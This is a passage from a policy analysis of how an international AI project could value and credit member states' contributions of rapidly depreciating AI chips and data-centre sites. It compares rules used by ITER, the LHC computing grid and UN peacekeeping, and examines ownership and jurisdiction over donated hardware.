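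AI companies can't indefinitely pay more to rent a chip than they earn from it. They charge for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. Silicon Data's average fell from 79 to 65 cents per million tokens in one week of November. Part of that drop may come from users moving to cheaper models. Better software also lets a chip produce more tokens an hour, so rents can rise for a while as token prices fall.

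### Newer chips and used chips

Because an H100 does the same work every year, the change in its rent is a rough measure of how fast computing gets cheaper. From early 2023 to October 2025, contract rents fell by about 21% a year, so a dollar bought about 26% more computing each year. On the composite, the gain was over 50% a year. But in spring 2026, a dollar bought less H100 time than it had six months before.

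The B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.94 an hour in November 2026, 2.2 times as much as an H100. This makes it hard to accept the claim in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, that Blackwell chips are about 25 times more efficient. If a B200 did anything close to 25 times the work per hour, customers would bid up its rent or abandon the H100. The figure may be true of some particular task, but it can't be true of most of the work people rent chips for.

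Older chips still become less valuable relative to newer ones, even when all rents are rising. In December 2025, an A100, the generation before the H100, rented for 64% as much as an H100. By November 2026, its rent had risen from $1.35 to $1.64 but was only 53% of the H100's. Between May and November, the short-term rent of a B200 rose 28%, much more than that of either older chip, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief based on Silicon Data's figures.

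Resale prices would largely show how fast AI chips lose value, but few used chips reach an open market. Cape Fear Advisors explain that operators rarely move a rack once they have installed it with its power and cooling. Loan agreements also bar CoreWeave and two other neoclouds from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. A member could run into the same restriction if it tried to buy used servers for the project or donate servers that a company had pledged to a bank. Anyone valuing a used chip will therefore usually have to estimate its fair value from what it can still earn.

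### When a chip is worth switching off

Once an owner has paid for a chip, it is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its running cost. The purchase price no longer matters, because the owner can't get it back by switching the chip off.

Suppose the rent starts at r dollars an hour and falls at a steady rate d, so that after t years it is r × e^(−dt). The running cost stays at c. The owner should retire the chip when the two are equal, which happens after

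T = ln(r/c) / d years.

With a rent of $2.00 and a running cost of $0.40, r/c is 5 and its natural logarithm is 1.61. If d = 0.3, the rent falls 26% a year and the chip is retired after 5.4 years. If d = 0.6, the rent falls 45% a year and the chip is retired after 2.7 years. These inputs are illustrative. The running cost is a little above the $0.25 used earlier for electricity and other costs, to leave room for staff and repairs.

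The two price series imply different lives for this chip. One-year contract prices fell at a rate of about 0.23 a year up to October 2025, which implies a life of almost seven years. The composite fell at about 0.42, which implies less than four. Much of the disagreement over whether chips last three years or six could therefore come from the choice of prices. A rise in rents also adds less life than one might expect, because the formula uses a logarithm. At d = 0.3, a lasting rise from $2.10 to $3.10 adds 1.3 years.

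The chip's value falls much faster than its remaining life. The next table shows the share of its total earnings, after running costs, that is still to come at each age. The table ignores interest, which would change the percentages somewhat.

| Age in years | Book value, six equal write-offs | Earnings still to come, d = 0.3 | Earnings still to come, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
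| 1 | 83% | 58% | 31% |
| 2 | 67% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 50% | 14% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | Under 1% | 0% |

At d = 0.3 the chip works for 5.4 years, so an assumed life of six years is nearly right. But after two years its book value is still 67% of its cost, while only 31% of its lifetime earnings remain. Zeoli similarly argues that a chip's earning power comes early and that none of the big cloud companies' depreciation schedules reflect this. For the project, how the loss of value is spread over a chip's life may matter more than whether the chip lasts five or six years.

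A share of a data centre's capacity loses value in the same way as the chips age. If the third state offers a fifth of its data centre for five years and never replaces the chips, an hour of use at the start of the fifth year is worth 30% of an hour at the start of the first. A promise to keep the chips up to date would be worth far more than a promise of the same number of machines without upgrades.

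A shortage of electricity can shorten a chip's life further. The Princeton note argues that an owner who can't get more power will replace old chips with new ones that earn more from the same supply. In the formula, this raises c, because keeping the old chip means giving up the profit on a new one. If that lost profit were 60 cents an hour, c would be $1.00. At d = 0.3, the owner would then retire the chip after 2.3 years, compared with 5.4 years for an owner with power to spare.

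The strength of this pressure depends on rents. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000. At Silicon Data's November rents, H100s earned $4.43 an hour per kilowatt and B200s earned $6.94. That is 57% more, but the owner has to pay for the new chips out of the extra income.

### Three years or six

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates gives the shortest estimate backed by figures: AI hardware loses its value in about three years (Tully 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*). By his figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

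Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and the return that investors expect. This is a sensible test of whether the chip was worth buying, but an owner who used it to decide when to switch chips off would lose money. The illustrative chip in the last section would earn about $22,000 before retirement if it were busy 80% of the time, so it was a bad purchase at $35,000, but it is still worth running for more than five years.

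His starting point also looks high. A profit of $36,000 a year is $4.11 an hour, more than the full rent on a typical one-year contract at any time since 2023. He probably started from something closer to posted rates, which makes the fall look steeper. Many H100s have now reached their fourth year. One that rents for $3.10 an hour and is busy 80% of the time brings in about $7,000 a year more than the full cost calculated earlier, $2.10 an hour, before staff and interest.

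Kshirsagar's argument in the Princeton note is more careful. Nvidia had told its critics that old chips find new buyers. He argues that this would justify writing chips off over five or six years only if there were enough buyers, new supply arrived slowly enough for them to absorb the old chips, and rental prices showed that the demand was real. He thinks all three conditions fail.

In 2026, some of the keenest customers for old chips were the AI laboratories themselves, which renewed their rentals of H100 clusters and so kept those chips off the market. This went against his argument that the market for older chips was only a fraction of the size of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and that the companies able to buy used chips were largely the ones that would be selling them. SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still be the cheapest way to do some kinds of training. Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation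 could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* quotes Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, joking in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips were plentiful you "couldn't give Hoppers away" (Hoppers are the H100 and H200). By September 2026 Huang was describing Nvidia's hardware as durable and in high demand for rental.

Kshirsagar also wrote that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, at a time when the H100 rented for $2.10 and the A100 for $1.35. This seems too strong even for December 2025. Both rents were more than three times the 40 cents assumed above for running costs, so his description would fit only if running costs were far higher.

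His worry about new supply has held up better. He compares it with Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30% of their value a year. For most of 2026, new chips arrived too slowly to cause a similar drop. The unsold servers of late November could be the start of one or a brief lull, and a few weeks of news is too little to tell which.

On the other side, SiliconANGLE expects a chip to spend one or two years training leading models, two more answering users' requests, and its last years on non-urgent work. It predicts that the big cloud companies will settle on depreciating chips over five years instead of six. SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it discusses are its sponsors. The A100 is the best evidence for this view. Nvidia launched it in 2020, so the first ones are now more than six years old, and in November A100s still rented for about four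 times their assumed running cost.

One of Europe's public supercomputers had 13,824 A100s in 2024. At $1.64 per chip-hour and 80% use, their time would be worth about $159 million a year, before running costs of perhaps $39 million. Commercial customers might pay less for time on a machine built for scientists.

Rajgopal warns that the fact that chips still work proves neither that the accounting was right nor that the investment paid off. The first A100s and H100s also happened to age during a shortage, which helped them hold their value. Burry's $176 billion estimate covers 2026 to 2028 and includes a lot of newer equipment, which its owners bought at higher prices and will have to rent out against more competition. We can't infer from the recovery in H100 rents how well this newer equipment will rent.

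Customers who commit for longer seem to expect rents to fall. From May to November, the short-term rent of a B200 rose 28%, while the price of a 12-month contract rose 22% and that of a 24-month contract 14%. The gap is wider for whole data centres. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts annual revenue per megawatt of capacity at about $40 million for contracts of three to six months and $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts. Some of this difference is a discount for the security of a long contract, and some of the long contracts may have been signed when rents were lower. Even so, a member that pledges capacity for five years should not expect the project to value it at the current short-term rent.

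The 2026 prices suggest that an H100 is worth running for more than three years. They support six years for some chips, though almost any chip had a customer that year. For a machine that a donor buys today, about four to six years of useful work seems a reasonable guess, with most of the value in the first two or three.

### Giving a site instead

Buildings lose value more slowly than chips. Starting in its 2027 financial year, Microsoft writes off some of its data-centre and office buildings over 25 years, up from 15, according to Digital Citizen. As with chips, a longer write-off period raises reported profit, so the change is not neutral evidence of how long the buildings last. But even when written off over 15 years, a building that cost $100 million would still be valued at $67 million in the books after five years, or $80 million if written off over 25. Chips that cost the same, written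 off over six years, would be down to $17 million.

Some parts of a data-centre site lose value faster than others. Nvidia's densest new racks need liquid cooling, so a hall designed for air-cooled machines may need expensive work before it can house them. The grid connection is probably the most durable part, because newer chips don't make it obsolete and it becomes more valuable when electricity is scarce. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that the prices of data-centre space and gas turbines were jumping along with chip rents.

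If the project ran for ten years and replaced its chips after five, it would spend 36 billion euros on chips and networking at the CFG budget's prices. The site would cost 6.5 billion euros, and most of it could be used for all ten years. A member that provided the site would therefore make a lasting contribution with one payment, while a member that provided the first set of chips would have to contribute again in year six or see its contribution lose almost all its value.

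The site is not necessarily the better gift. It can't compute anything without chips, and a project that wants to train a leading model soon may care far more about the next two years than the next twenty. The donor of a site also takes less risk, since it keeps the building if the project fails, whereas a state that shipped its accelerators abroad would at best get back some ageing chips.

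## Rules for crediting a contribution that loses value

Because a chip loses most of its value in two or three years, the project's members have to agree on when to value it as well as how. They could value it once, at the start, as ITER does. They could also measure how much computing each member supplies every year, as the computing grid of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) does, or record a monthly rent for as long as a machine works, as UN peacekeeping does. Each of these methods has been in use for close to twenty years or longer. None of the three organisations deals mainly in AI chips, so an AI project would have to change some of their rules.

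### ITER sets one value in advance

ITER's members divide construction costs into elevenths. Europe, the host, covers five, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover one each, or about 9.1%. Members provide about 90% of the components in kind, according to slides from the ITER Organization's *WAAS Talks on Science for Human Security* (2026).

During the treaty negotiations, the ITER members divided the components by their value in the ITER Unit of Account, a currency invented for the purpose. One unit was worth $1,000 in January 1989. A member fulfils its share when the values of its components add up to it, as the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* explains. For each package of work, the ITER Organization and the member's own ITER agency sign an agreement that sets the technical requirements and the value in units. The Organization then records the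 units in stages, as it confirms that the agency has reached each milestone.

A member receives the same number of units whatever the work actually costs. Suppose it takes on a part valued at 10,000 units, which was 20.8 million euros in 2024. If its factories spend 35 million, it still receives 10,000 units and pays the other 14.2 million itself. If they spend 15 million, it keeps the saving. The organisation therefore doesn't have to audit factories in seven economies with very different wages. A member also can't avoid the loss on an underpriced job by handing it back. According to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report*, a member that transfers work to the organisation pays extra cash to cover the difference between the expected cost and the value in units.

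By the end of 2024, the organisation had recorded 1.8 million units of in-kind contributions, worth about 3.8 billion euros at that year's rate.

| Member | Agreed share of construction | Share of in-kind value recorded by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| China | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| India | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 7.4% |
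| United States | 9.1% | 6.1% |

Japan and the United States have equal shares in ITER, yet Japan's recorded total was more than three times as large. Much of the difference goes back to 2005, when Japan gave up its bid to host the project and Europe agreed to let Japanese industry make part of the European share. The American total also depends on which milestones the US agency has reached, so it doesn't show how much the United States has spent.

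Europe's units were worth about 1.4 billion euros at the end of 2024. Years earlier, the EU had estimated its whole contribution at 6.6 billion, according to the ITER Organization. The larger figure includes cash and parts that Europe had yet to deliver, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the gap is so wide that European taxpayers have probably paid far more for their parts than the recorded value.

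ITER has also run very late. Nuclear Engineering International reports that its first plasma slipped from 2018 to 2025 before the project announced another plan in June 2024. Research is now due to begin in 2034. Repairs to sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and to its thermal shield interrupted one stage of assembly for nearly two years. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports a warning from European auditors that changes to the plan increase the legal, technical and financial risks for Europe's ITER agency.

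The fixed value makes each member pay for its own overruns, but all members pay for delays, which prolong shared expenses such as staff. ITER's central organisation spent 189 million euros on staff in 2024. Delay would be worse for an AI project because chips lose value while they wait to be installed. If one member delivers $300 million of accelerators and another finishes the building a year late, the chips lose $90 million at a price decline of 30% a year.

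ITER also raises the euro value of its unit every year in line with consumer prices. The rate rose from 1,975 euros in 2023 to 2,082 in 2024, or 5.4%. This makes sense for steel and labour but not for chips, because a member that paid cash in a later year would get fewer units for each euro even though each euro bought more computing.

ITER's accountants use the agreed values partly because they have no better way to find the fair value of one-off fusion parts. Accelerators have market prices, so an AI project that fixed their value in advance would ignore better information.

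### The LHC grid counts what members supply each year

The LHC's experiments produce more data than CERN's own computers can process. Institutes in more than 40 countries supply most of the rest of the computing through the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid. CERN has said the grid has about 1.4 million processor cores and 1.5 exabytes (1.5 billion gigabytes) of storage at some 170 sites.

Each year, the experiments estimate how much processing, disk and tape they will need. Independent reviewers check the estimates, and national funding agencies then pledge amounts for the year that starts in April. The agencies don't have to cover the full request, and their pledges sometimes fall short of it.

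Disk and tape are easy to count, because a terabyte is the same amount of storage on an old disk as on a new one. Processors need a benchmark, a standard test of speed. Since April 2023 the grid has used HEPScore23, which runs samples of the experiments' own software. The previous benchmark used a general set of test programs from 2006, and its scores had gradually stopped matching how fast machines ran LHC software. Engineers set the new test's scale so that a reference machine had the same score on both, and sites could keep the old scores of machines they already owned.

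Suppose a site has 1,000 cores that each score 15, giving it 15,000 units. If all of them work through a 30-day month, the site delivers 10.8 million unit-hours. In its accounts, the grid compares this total with the pledge. The machines' cost and age make no difference. An agency that pledges the same capacity every year has to replace old machines, but the replacements tend to be cheaper. The grid's planners have long assumed constant budgets and counted on falling prices to increase capacity by roughly 10 to 20% a year.

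Sites have often delivered more processing than they pledged, because they let the experiments use machines that would otherwise be idle. They have less spare storage, and an experiment that gets too little disk has to keep fewer copies of its data. An AI project would probably benefit less from idle machines, because a large training run needs thousands of accelerators at the same time, while physicists can split their work into many small jobs that run wherever a core is free.

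The agreement behind the grid isn't legally binding. An agency that falls short may have to explain itself to the others, but it doesn't pay a fine.

### The UN pays rent

Countries that send troops on UN peacekeeping missions bring their own trucks and generators, keep ownership of them and receive a monthly payment. Until 1996, the UN surveyed the equipment on arrival and departure to calculate its depreciation. It then switched to standard rates, partly to reduce paperwork, according to the United Nations' *Manual on Policies and Procedures concerning the Reimbursement and Control* (2020). The Pentagon's trouble with its armoured vehicles suggests the change was sensible.

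The rate starts from a "generic fair market value" for each type of equipment, which the UN calculates from prices that contributing countries report. It takes the lower of two amounts: what contributors paid, adjusted for inflation and earlier use, or what a replacement would cost. The monthly rate for a machine without maintenance, called a dry lease, is

V / (12 × L) + (V × f) / 12

where V is the generic value, L is the useful life in years, and f is a yearly allowance for accidental loss or damage.

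The UN's rate table values a cherry picker, a crane that lifts workers in a bucket, at $46,684 and gives it a useful life of 15 years. Spreading that value over 180 months gives $259 a month. The loss allowance raises this to a dry rate of $263, and maintenance adds $173, for a total of $436. *Technical Updates to the COE Manual*, from the UN Department of Operational Support, proposed these figures for the manual's 2023 edition. The entry lists the loss allowance as 0.5% a year, which would add $19 a month. The $263 rate fits an allowance of 0.1%, so either the 0.5% or the $263 is probably wrong.

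The 2020 edition had a much larger mistake in the same entry. Somebody had typed the crane's value as $466,845, ten times too high, and the manual's rates were based on that figure. By the formula, the dry rate would have been about $2,600 a month. When countries share a table, one such error affects every country that supplies that machine.

An accelerator worth $30,000, with a useful life of five years and a loss allowance of 1%, would earn $525 a month. A state that lent 10,000 of them would receive $63 million a year. The rate doesn't depend on the age of the machine, so the owner of an old supercomputer could still earn something after writing it down to zero.

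The UN pays only for equipment that works. When the contributor is responsible for maintenance, the UN reduces the payment if fewer than 90% of the promised vehicles are usable. The loss allowance covers accidents, so contributors can't make further claims for them. If an attack destroys an item worth at least $100,000, the UN pays the item's generic value minus the rent the UN has already paid.

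This last rule has the odd effect that the UN owes more for a destroyed vehicle if it had spent time broken, and the UN Secretariat (2025) has proposed to change this. Suppose a vehicle worth $180,000 earns about $1,000 a month in rent when it works, and an attack destroys it after five years. The UN owes $120,000 if the vehicle worked the whole time, but $156,000 if it was broken for three of those years, because the UN has then paid only $24,000 in rent. The Secretariat wants to subtract rent for the whole period, whether or not the vehicle worked. An AI project that insured lent accelerators in the same way would need a similar correction.

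The bigger problem for computing is that the rates change slowly. Countries review them every three years, using prices they report themselves. For the 2026 review, they reported prices from 2024, and a country without new data could ask the UN to enter the existing rates instead, according to the UN Department of Operational Support's *Triennial Comprehensive Review of Reimbursement Rates*. An earlier working group wanted the system to stay valid as prices go "up or down as new technology is developed", according to the same document.

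In January 2026, however, the countries settled on a uniform increase of 1.58%, according to the UN Department of Operational Support's *Rates of Reimbursement* (2026). A single percentage can't reflect both rising truck prices and falling computer prices.

New kinds of equipment have no standard UN rate until a review adds one. In the meantime, the UN negotiates each case separately, which can delay deployment, as the UN Secretariat's *Modernization of Contingent-Owned Equipment* (2025) acknowledges. If an AI project set its rates by chip model, a large share of the chips it wanted most would have no standard rate. It would do better to set a rate per unit of computing power.

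### Two states that each spend $300 million

Suppose State A gives 10,000 accelerators in year one, at $30,000 each. State B spends $60 million on new capacity at the start of each year for five years. The price of computing power falls 30% a year, and no accelerators fail. In the table, one "chip" is the computing power of one of State A's accelerators, so a newer accelerator may count as several.

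| Year | Price of one chip's computing power | A's capacity | B's capacity | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 83% |
| 2 | $21,000 | 10,000 | 4,857 | 67% |
| 3 | $14,700 | 10,000 | 8,939 | 53% |
| 4 | $10,290 | 10,000 | 14,770 | 40% |
| 5 | $7,203 | 10,000 | 23,100 | 30% |

Over the five years, A supplies 50,000 chip-years and B about 53,700. Both have spent $300 million, but the rules record different totals.

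| Rule | Recorded for A | Recorded for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, at the price on delivery | $300 million | $300 million | 50% |
| Annual benchmark pledges, added up | 50,000 chip-years | 53,700 chip-years | 48% |
| Rent based on each chip's purchase price | $300 million | $180 million | 62.5% |
| Rent based on the current price of computing | $166 million | $122 million | 58% |

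Both rental rows use the UN formula with a useful life of five years and no loss allowance. In the first, each chip earns a fifth of its purchase price each year. B gets less because most of its chips still have years of useful life left when the project ends, and B would earn the other $120 million if the project continued. In the second, the yearly rate per chip falls from $6,000 in year one to $1,441 in year five, in line with the price of computing.

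If the project allocates votes by recorded value, A has a majority under both kinds of rent, B has one under annual pledges, and they tie under fixed value. The split also depends on whether the project adds up the years. If it reset votes every year according to current capacity, A would start with 83% of the votes and end with 30%.

The first row assumes that the project values B's chips when it receives them. ITER sets the value when it assigns the work, and doing the same for chips would be a costly mistake. Suppose B promised in year one to deliver 2,000 chips a year for five years, and the project valued all 10,000 at $30,000 each at that point. Prices would fall while B waited, so the chips would cost it only $166 million. B would receive the same credit as A while spending 55% as much and supplying 60% as much computing. ITER's rule makes donors pay when costs rise, but with chips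 it would mostly let them profit from falling costs.

Three-year reviews like the UN's would have a similar effect under a rental rule. The rate would still be $6,000 in year three, when B could buy a chip's worth of computing for $14,700. If the project paid rent in cash, its bill over five years would be 36% higher than with yearly reviews. If it only recorded the rent, both states would benefit, so A's share would fall only from 58% to 56%.

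### How much is a head start worth?

B's total is larger only because of the last year. After three years, A has supplied about two-thirds of all the computing, and B doesn't catch up until around September of year five. If the project's main purpose is to train a model before a rival does, its members might reasonably think A has given much more.

Members could deal with this by giving less weight to later years. If a chip-year counts for 7% less with each year of delay, A and B get almost exactly equal shares. Any larger discount gives A the larger share. At 30%, A's share is 58%, the same as with a rent based on current prices, because that rent also falls by 30% a year.

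How fast prices fall also matters. If the price of new computing had fallen 20% a year in the example, close to the pace at which H100 contract rents fell up to late 2025, B would have supplied only 42,000 chip-years. In a year like 2026, when rents rose, waiting would have been purely a loss.

Early computing isn't always more useful, though. The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of a single leading training run would grow about thirteenfold between 2025 and 2028. If the project trains its most important model in year five, it will need the largest cluster it can get then, and B can offer more than twice as much capacity as A. B's chips would be harder to use together because they are of five different ages, but the newest third of its capacity would come from a single purchase. Late capacity is also just as good as early capacity for running a finished model.

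No discount rate is neutral. I expect states that already own chips to argue for a high rate and states that plan to build to argue for a low one. They would probably agree more easily before they know exactly who will contribute what.

### How donors could take advantage of each rule

A fixed value is most attractive to a donor with old stock. Suppose a state gives accelerators that it bought two years ago for $30,000 each, and the same computing power now costs $14,700 new. A project that accepted the purchase price would record more than twice what the gift is worth. The UN avoids this by using the replacement cost whenever it is lower. ITER relies on its technical requirements, and a member gets no credit for a part that doesn't meet them.

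Even if the project values the chips correctly on the day they are contributed, a donor whose credit is fixed that day has no further interest in whether they keep working. The project could hold back part of the credit and record it over two or three years, provided that at least 90% of the chips still work. The UN uses the same threshold, but it also pays rent for equipment, which the project would not do. The rule would be unfair to the donor if chips failed because the project had housed them badly, so the two sides would need to agree on who investigates failures.

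Benchmark scores can also be gamed. A chip maker can tune its software for a well-known test without making the project's real work faster. A donor can quote a chip's speed at calculations with very short numbers, which are faster but not precise enough for every task. Testing chips one at a time would also miss a slow network between them, which can ruin a large training run.

The LHC grid reduces this risk by testing machines on the experiments' own software, so tuning a machine for the test is useful to everyone. An AI project could do the same by running a sample of its own training work across the whole cluster, at times the donor doesn't choose. But the project might want to keep its training methods secret from a donor's engineers, whereas physicists can share their software freely. Its methods would also change quickly, so the test would need updating. Each new version would shift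 recorded value from some members to others, giving the losers a reason to block it. Keeping the old scores for existing machines, as the grid allowed, would make a new test easier to accept.

A contributor that earns rent on its machines has an incentive to provide ones that are present and working but not much use. In *Linking Reimbursement of Major Equipment to Usage* (2025), the UN Secretariat objects that an idle vehicle earns as much as one in heavy use, although it needs little maintenance. It proposes paying half the normal rate for a working support vehicle that nobody drives. The rate would rise to 60% for up to 25 kilometres a month, 90% for up to 250, 100% for up to 500 and 105% beyond that. Payment for generators would depend on how much electricity they produce.

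The UN would first have to fit 6,500 vehicles with tracking devices, at a cost of about $1,060 each over three years, and the new rates would start in mid-2029 at the earliest. An AI project could measure use more easily, because data centres already record how busy each accelerator is. But if the project pays for use, a donor that controls the machines could run pointless calculations to raise the figure, so the project should count only its own jobs.

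Another difference is that a peacekeeping unit decides how often to drive its trucks, whereas the project would decide how much work to send to a member's data centre. If the project sent none because its researchers weren't ready, the donor would still have given up the machines. It therefore seems fair to pay most of the rent for availability, as long as the project agreed beforehand that it wanted the capacity.

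### When a government changes its mind

State A delivers its whole contribution in year one, so a later government can't reduce it through budget cuts. State B has to budget $60 million every year for five years, probably through at least one election.

If B stops paying after two years but leaves its machines running, it will have spent 40% of the money and will supply 21,400 chip-years, also 40% of what it promised. If it also takes the machines back, the project will have received only 6,900 chip-years, or 13%. Because falling prices put most of B's capacity in the last two years, the project loses far more computing from an early withdrawal than one would expect from the money spent.

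Under annual pledges, B would at least stop gaining recorded value when it stopped supplying computing. That is fair to the other members but doesn't help the project finish a training run. A binding five-year commitment would offer more protection, but governments may resist it, since a finance ministry might well prefer a pledge it can quietly reduce. Biljesko and colleagues note that in European research consortia, a member's liability for the consortium's debts can extend to in-kind contributions it has legally committed to make.

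The project can also end a contribution for political reasons. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, but kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, that runs a large grid site. The LHC grid has enough sites to survive losing one, but an AI project with one to five campuses could lose a fifth or more of its computing at once.

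Fixed values also have a political weakness. In year five, A supplies 30% of the capacity but still has half of the recorded value, and it need not contribute again to keep it. If votes follow recorded value, A could outvote newer members that are paying for most of the machines. The project could let recorded value expire as the chips age, but then a state that spent $300 million in year one might have no votes left by the time the model was finished. That would discourage the early contributions that an urgent project needs.

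### Matching the rule to the gift

For accelerators that a member gives outright, a fixed value works best. The donor can't improve or withdraw them afterwards, so there is little reason to keep adjusting its credit. The project should set the value once it has received and tested the chips, use the lower of the price paid and the current replacement cost, and hold back part of the credit in case many fail early. If a member gives a building or a grid connection, ITER's practice of raising the value in line with consumer prices is reasonable, because those assets don't get cheaper as computing does.

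Annual pledges in benchmark units work well for cloud credits, because the provider can't inflate its contribution by raising its prices. The provider can choose which machines to use and replace them when it likes, as computing sites for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) do.

A capacity share most resembles peacekeeping equipment, because the donor keeps the machines and has to maintain them. Rent gives the donor a reason to do so every month. The project should set the rent per unit of measured computing and revise it at least once a year. A donor that replaced its old chips with faster ones would then earn more, which would not happen if the value were fixed at the start.

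Using different rules side by side lets donors choose the form of contribution that earns the most credit. In the example, B is credited with $300 million if it gives its chips away, but only $122 million if it lends them at a rent based on current prices. B still owns the chips when the loan ends, but by then new capacity of the same size would cost only $116 million. Lending therefore leaves B at least $62 million worse off than giving, and few donors would lend on those terms.

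The UN formula causes this gap because it charges a fifth of the value each year, while the price of computing falls by 30%. If the project set the yearly rent at 30% of the current price, B would earn $184 million in rent and keep capacity with a replacement cost of $116 million, for a total of $300 million. A would earn $250 million and keep capacity with a replacement cost of $50 million, for the same total. Lending would then be worth as much as giving for both.

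Real chips also wear out and lose software support, and lenders expect interest, so the rent would have to be somewhat higher than this. The project would need to base the rent on observed prices. If the project had fixed a schedule in 2025 that assumed a 30% fall every year, it would have badly underpaid anyone who lent it H100s in 2026.

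## Who owns and governs donated hardware

The project has to be able to count on using the machines it is lent. That depends on four things that people often call "ownership" without distinguishing them. Title is legal ownership, including the right to sell a machine or use it as collateral. Possession is physically holding the machine. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people and things, usually those in its territory. Operational control is the practical ability to run a machine, halt it or deny others its use.

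### One data centre, four parties

Suppose Canada buys 20,000 accelerators and lends them to the project. No Canadian site has enough electricity available, so the chips go into a data center in Finland that a Dutch company owns and guards. The project's engineers work from Geneva and hold the administrator passwords. Canada has title, the Dutch company has possession, Finland has jurisdiction, and the project has most of the operational control.

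Each of the four can cause trouble for the others. Canada could sell the chips or borrow against them. The company can switch off the power, so it has some operational control regardless of the contract. Finland can order the company's staff to lock the project out. The project can start and stop calculations, but only while the power is on. The Netherlands also has some control over the hall because the company is Dutch, and the United States may have some over the chips through its export rules.

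If Canada had put the chips in its own data centre at home, it would own them, possess them and have jurisdiction over them. The project would have only the rights Canada had promised it and whatever technical control it could build into the machines.

### What existing agreements provide

The 1998 International Space Station treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), lets each partner own the parts it supplies to the shared station. The partners are Canada, Japan, Russia, the United States and a group of European states acting as one. Each registers its own parts as space objects and keeps jurisdiction and control over them.

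In return, a partner must keep its parts working and give the others their agreed share of access. It can't transfer a part to an outsider unless the other partners agree. A partner that owns a laboratory on the station doesn't thereby own what others discover there. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for models that the project trains on a donor's machines.

On the International Space Station, the partner that supplies a laboratory decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful, but can't use this power to cut other partners off from the station's shared resources. In an AI project, the cluster is both the laboratory and the shared resource, so a donor with the same power could halt a training run by declaring it military. The project could reduce this risk by requiring donors to raise any objections before a run starts.

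Any partner can leave the International Space Station with a year's notice. Because the treaty classes Canada's contribution, which includes the station's robotic arm, as essential, Canada must make sure the United States can still use the Canadian parts if it leaves, and must provide any drawings, software and spares the United States asks for. If Canada transfers the parts themselves, the United States must pay adequate compensation. An AI project could require any departing member to sell or lease its machines to the others at the current market price.

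The treaty offers less protection against a partner that runs short of money. Each partner's financial obligations depend on its legislature approving the funds. The partners have also waived most claims against each other for damage, including lost revenue, unless the harm was deliberate. If an AI project copied these terms, a member would probably owe the others nothing if its data centre broke down during a training run.

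The International Space Station is in orbit, where no state has territory, so the partners could give each partner jurisdiction over the parts it registered. Hardware on the ground is already under the host state's jurisdiction. A treaty could confirm Canada's title to the accelerators in Finland, but Canada would still need Finnish courts and police to enforce it.

Under a 2021 European Union regulation, a joint body called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking owns each of the Union's public supercomputers, either alone or with others. Each machine must be in a member state, where a "hosting entity", usually a national computing centre, operates it. The host's government or its partners must show that they will pay the costs the Union doesn't cover for as long as the Joint Undertaking owns the machine. A state that already hosts a large machine must wait at least five years before it can bid for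 the next generation, which spreads the machines among member states.

Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* includes a clause that lets the Joint Undertaking transfer the machine to the host, sell it or scrap it five years or more after it passes its acceptance test, if both sides agree. This arrangement suits accelerators well because the joint body owns the chips during the years when they generate most of their lifetime profit, and the host may still get a machine that is worth running.

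A 2026 amendment provides the legal basis for the European Union's share of computing time at the planned gigafactories, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). In the LHC grid, national institutes own and run the machines they pledge and do not share title to them.

CERN and ITER have immunities under agreements with their host states (Switzerland and France for CERN, France for ITER). These agreements bar officials from entering the organizations' premises without permission, protect their property from requisition, and block most lawsuits against them in national courts. A donor in dispute with an AI project that had similar immunities might have to rely on arbitration.

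A host state can still affect an organisation with immunities. ITER must follow French nuclear safety rules, and in early 2022 the French regulator withheld permission for a stage of the reactor's assembly. CERN buys its electricity from outside, and in 2022 it stopped its accelerators two weeks early to ease strain on supply during Europe's energy crisis. The equipment in the CFG plan would draw 470 megawatts, more than twice CERN's peak demand.

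Estonia has protected its servers abroad without setting up an international organisation. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases on Estonian servers in a Luxembourg data centre, so that the Estonian state could keep working after an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg may not search or requisition the servers in this "data embassy", and its officials need Estonia's consent to enter the rooms.

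Canada could ask Finland for similar terms, but Finland would have to give up its powers over a much larger site, which might be doing work Finland considered dangerous. Estonia still has the original databases at home, so it would lose only a backup if Luxembourg broke the agreement, whereas the project might have no second cluster.

| Arrangement | Who has title | Who operates the machines | Whose law applies |
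|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | The partner that supplied the part | The same partner, under joint plans | Mainly that partner's |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | The joint body, alone or with others | A national computing centre | The host state's and the EU's |
| LHC grid | National institutes | The same institutes | The host state's |
| CERN and ITER sites | Mostly the organisation | The organisation | The host state's, limited by immunities |
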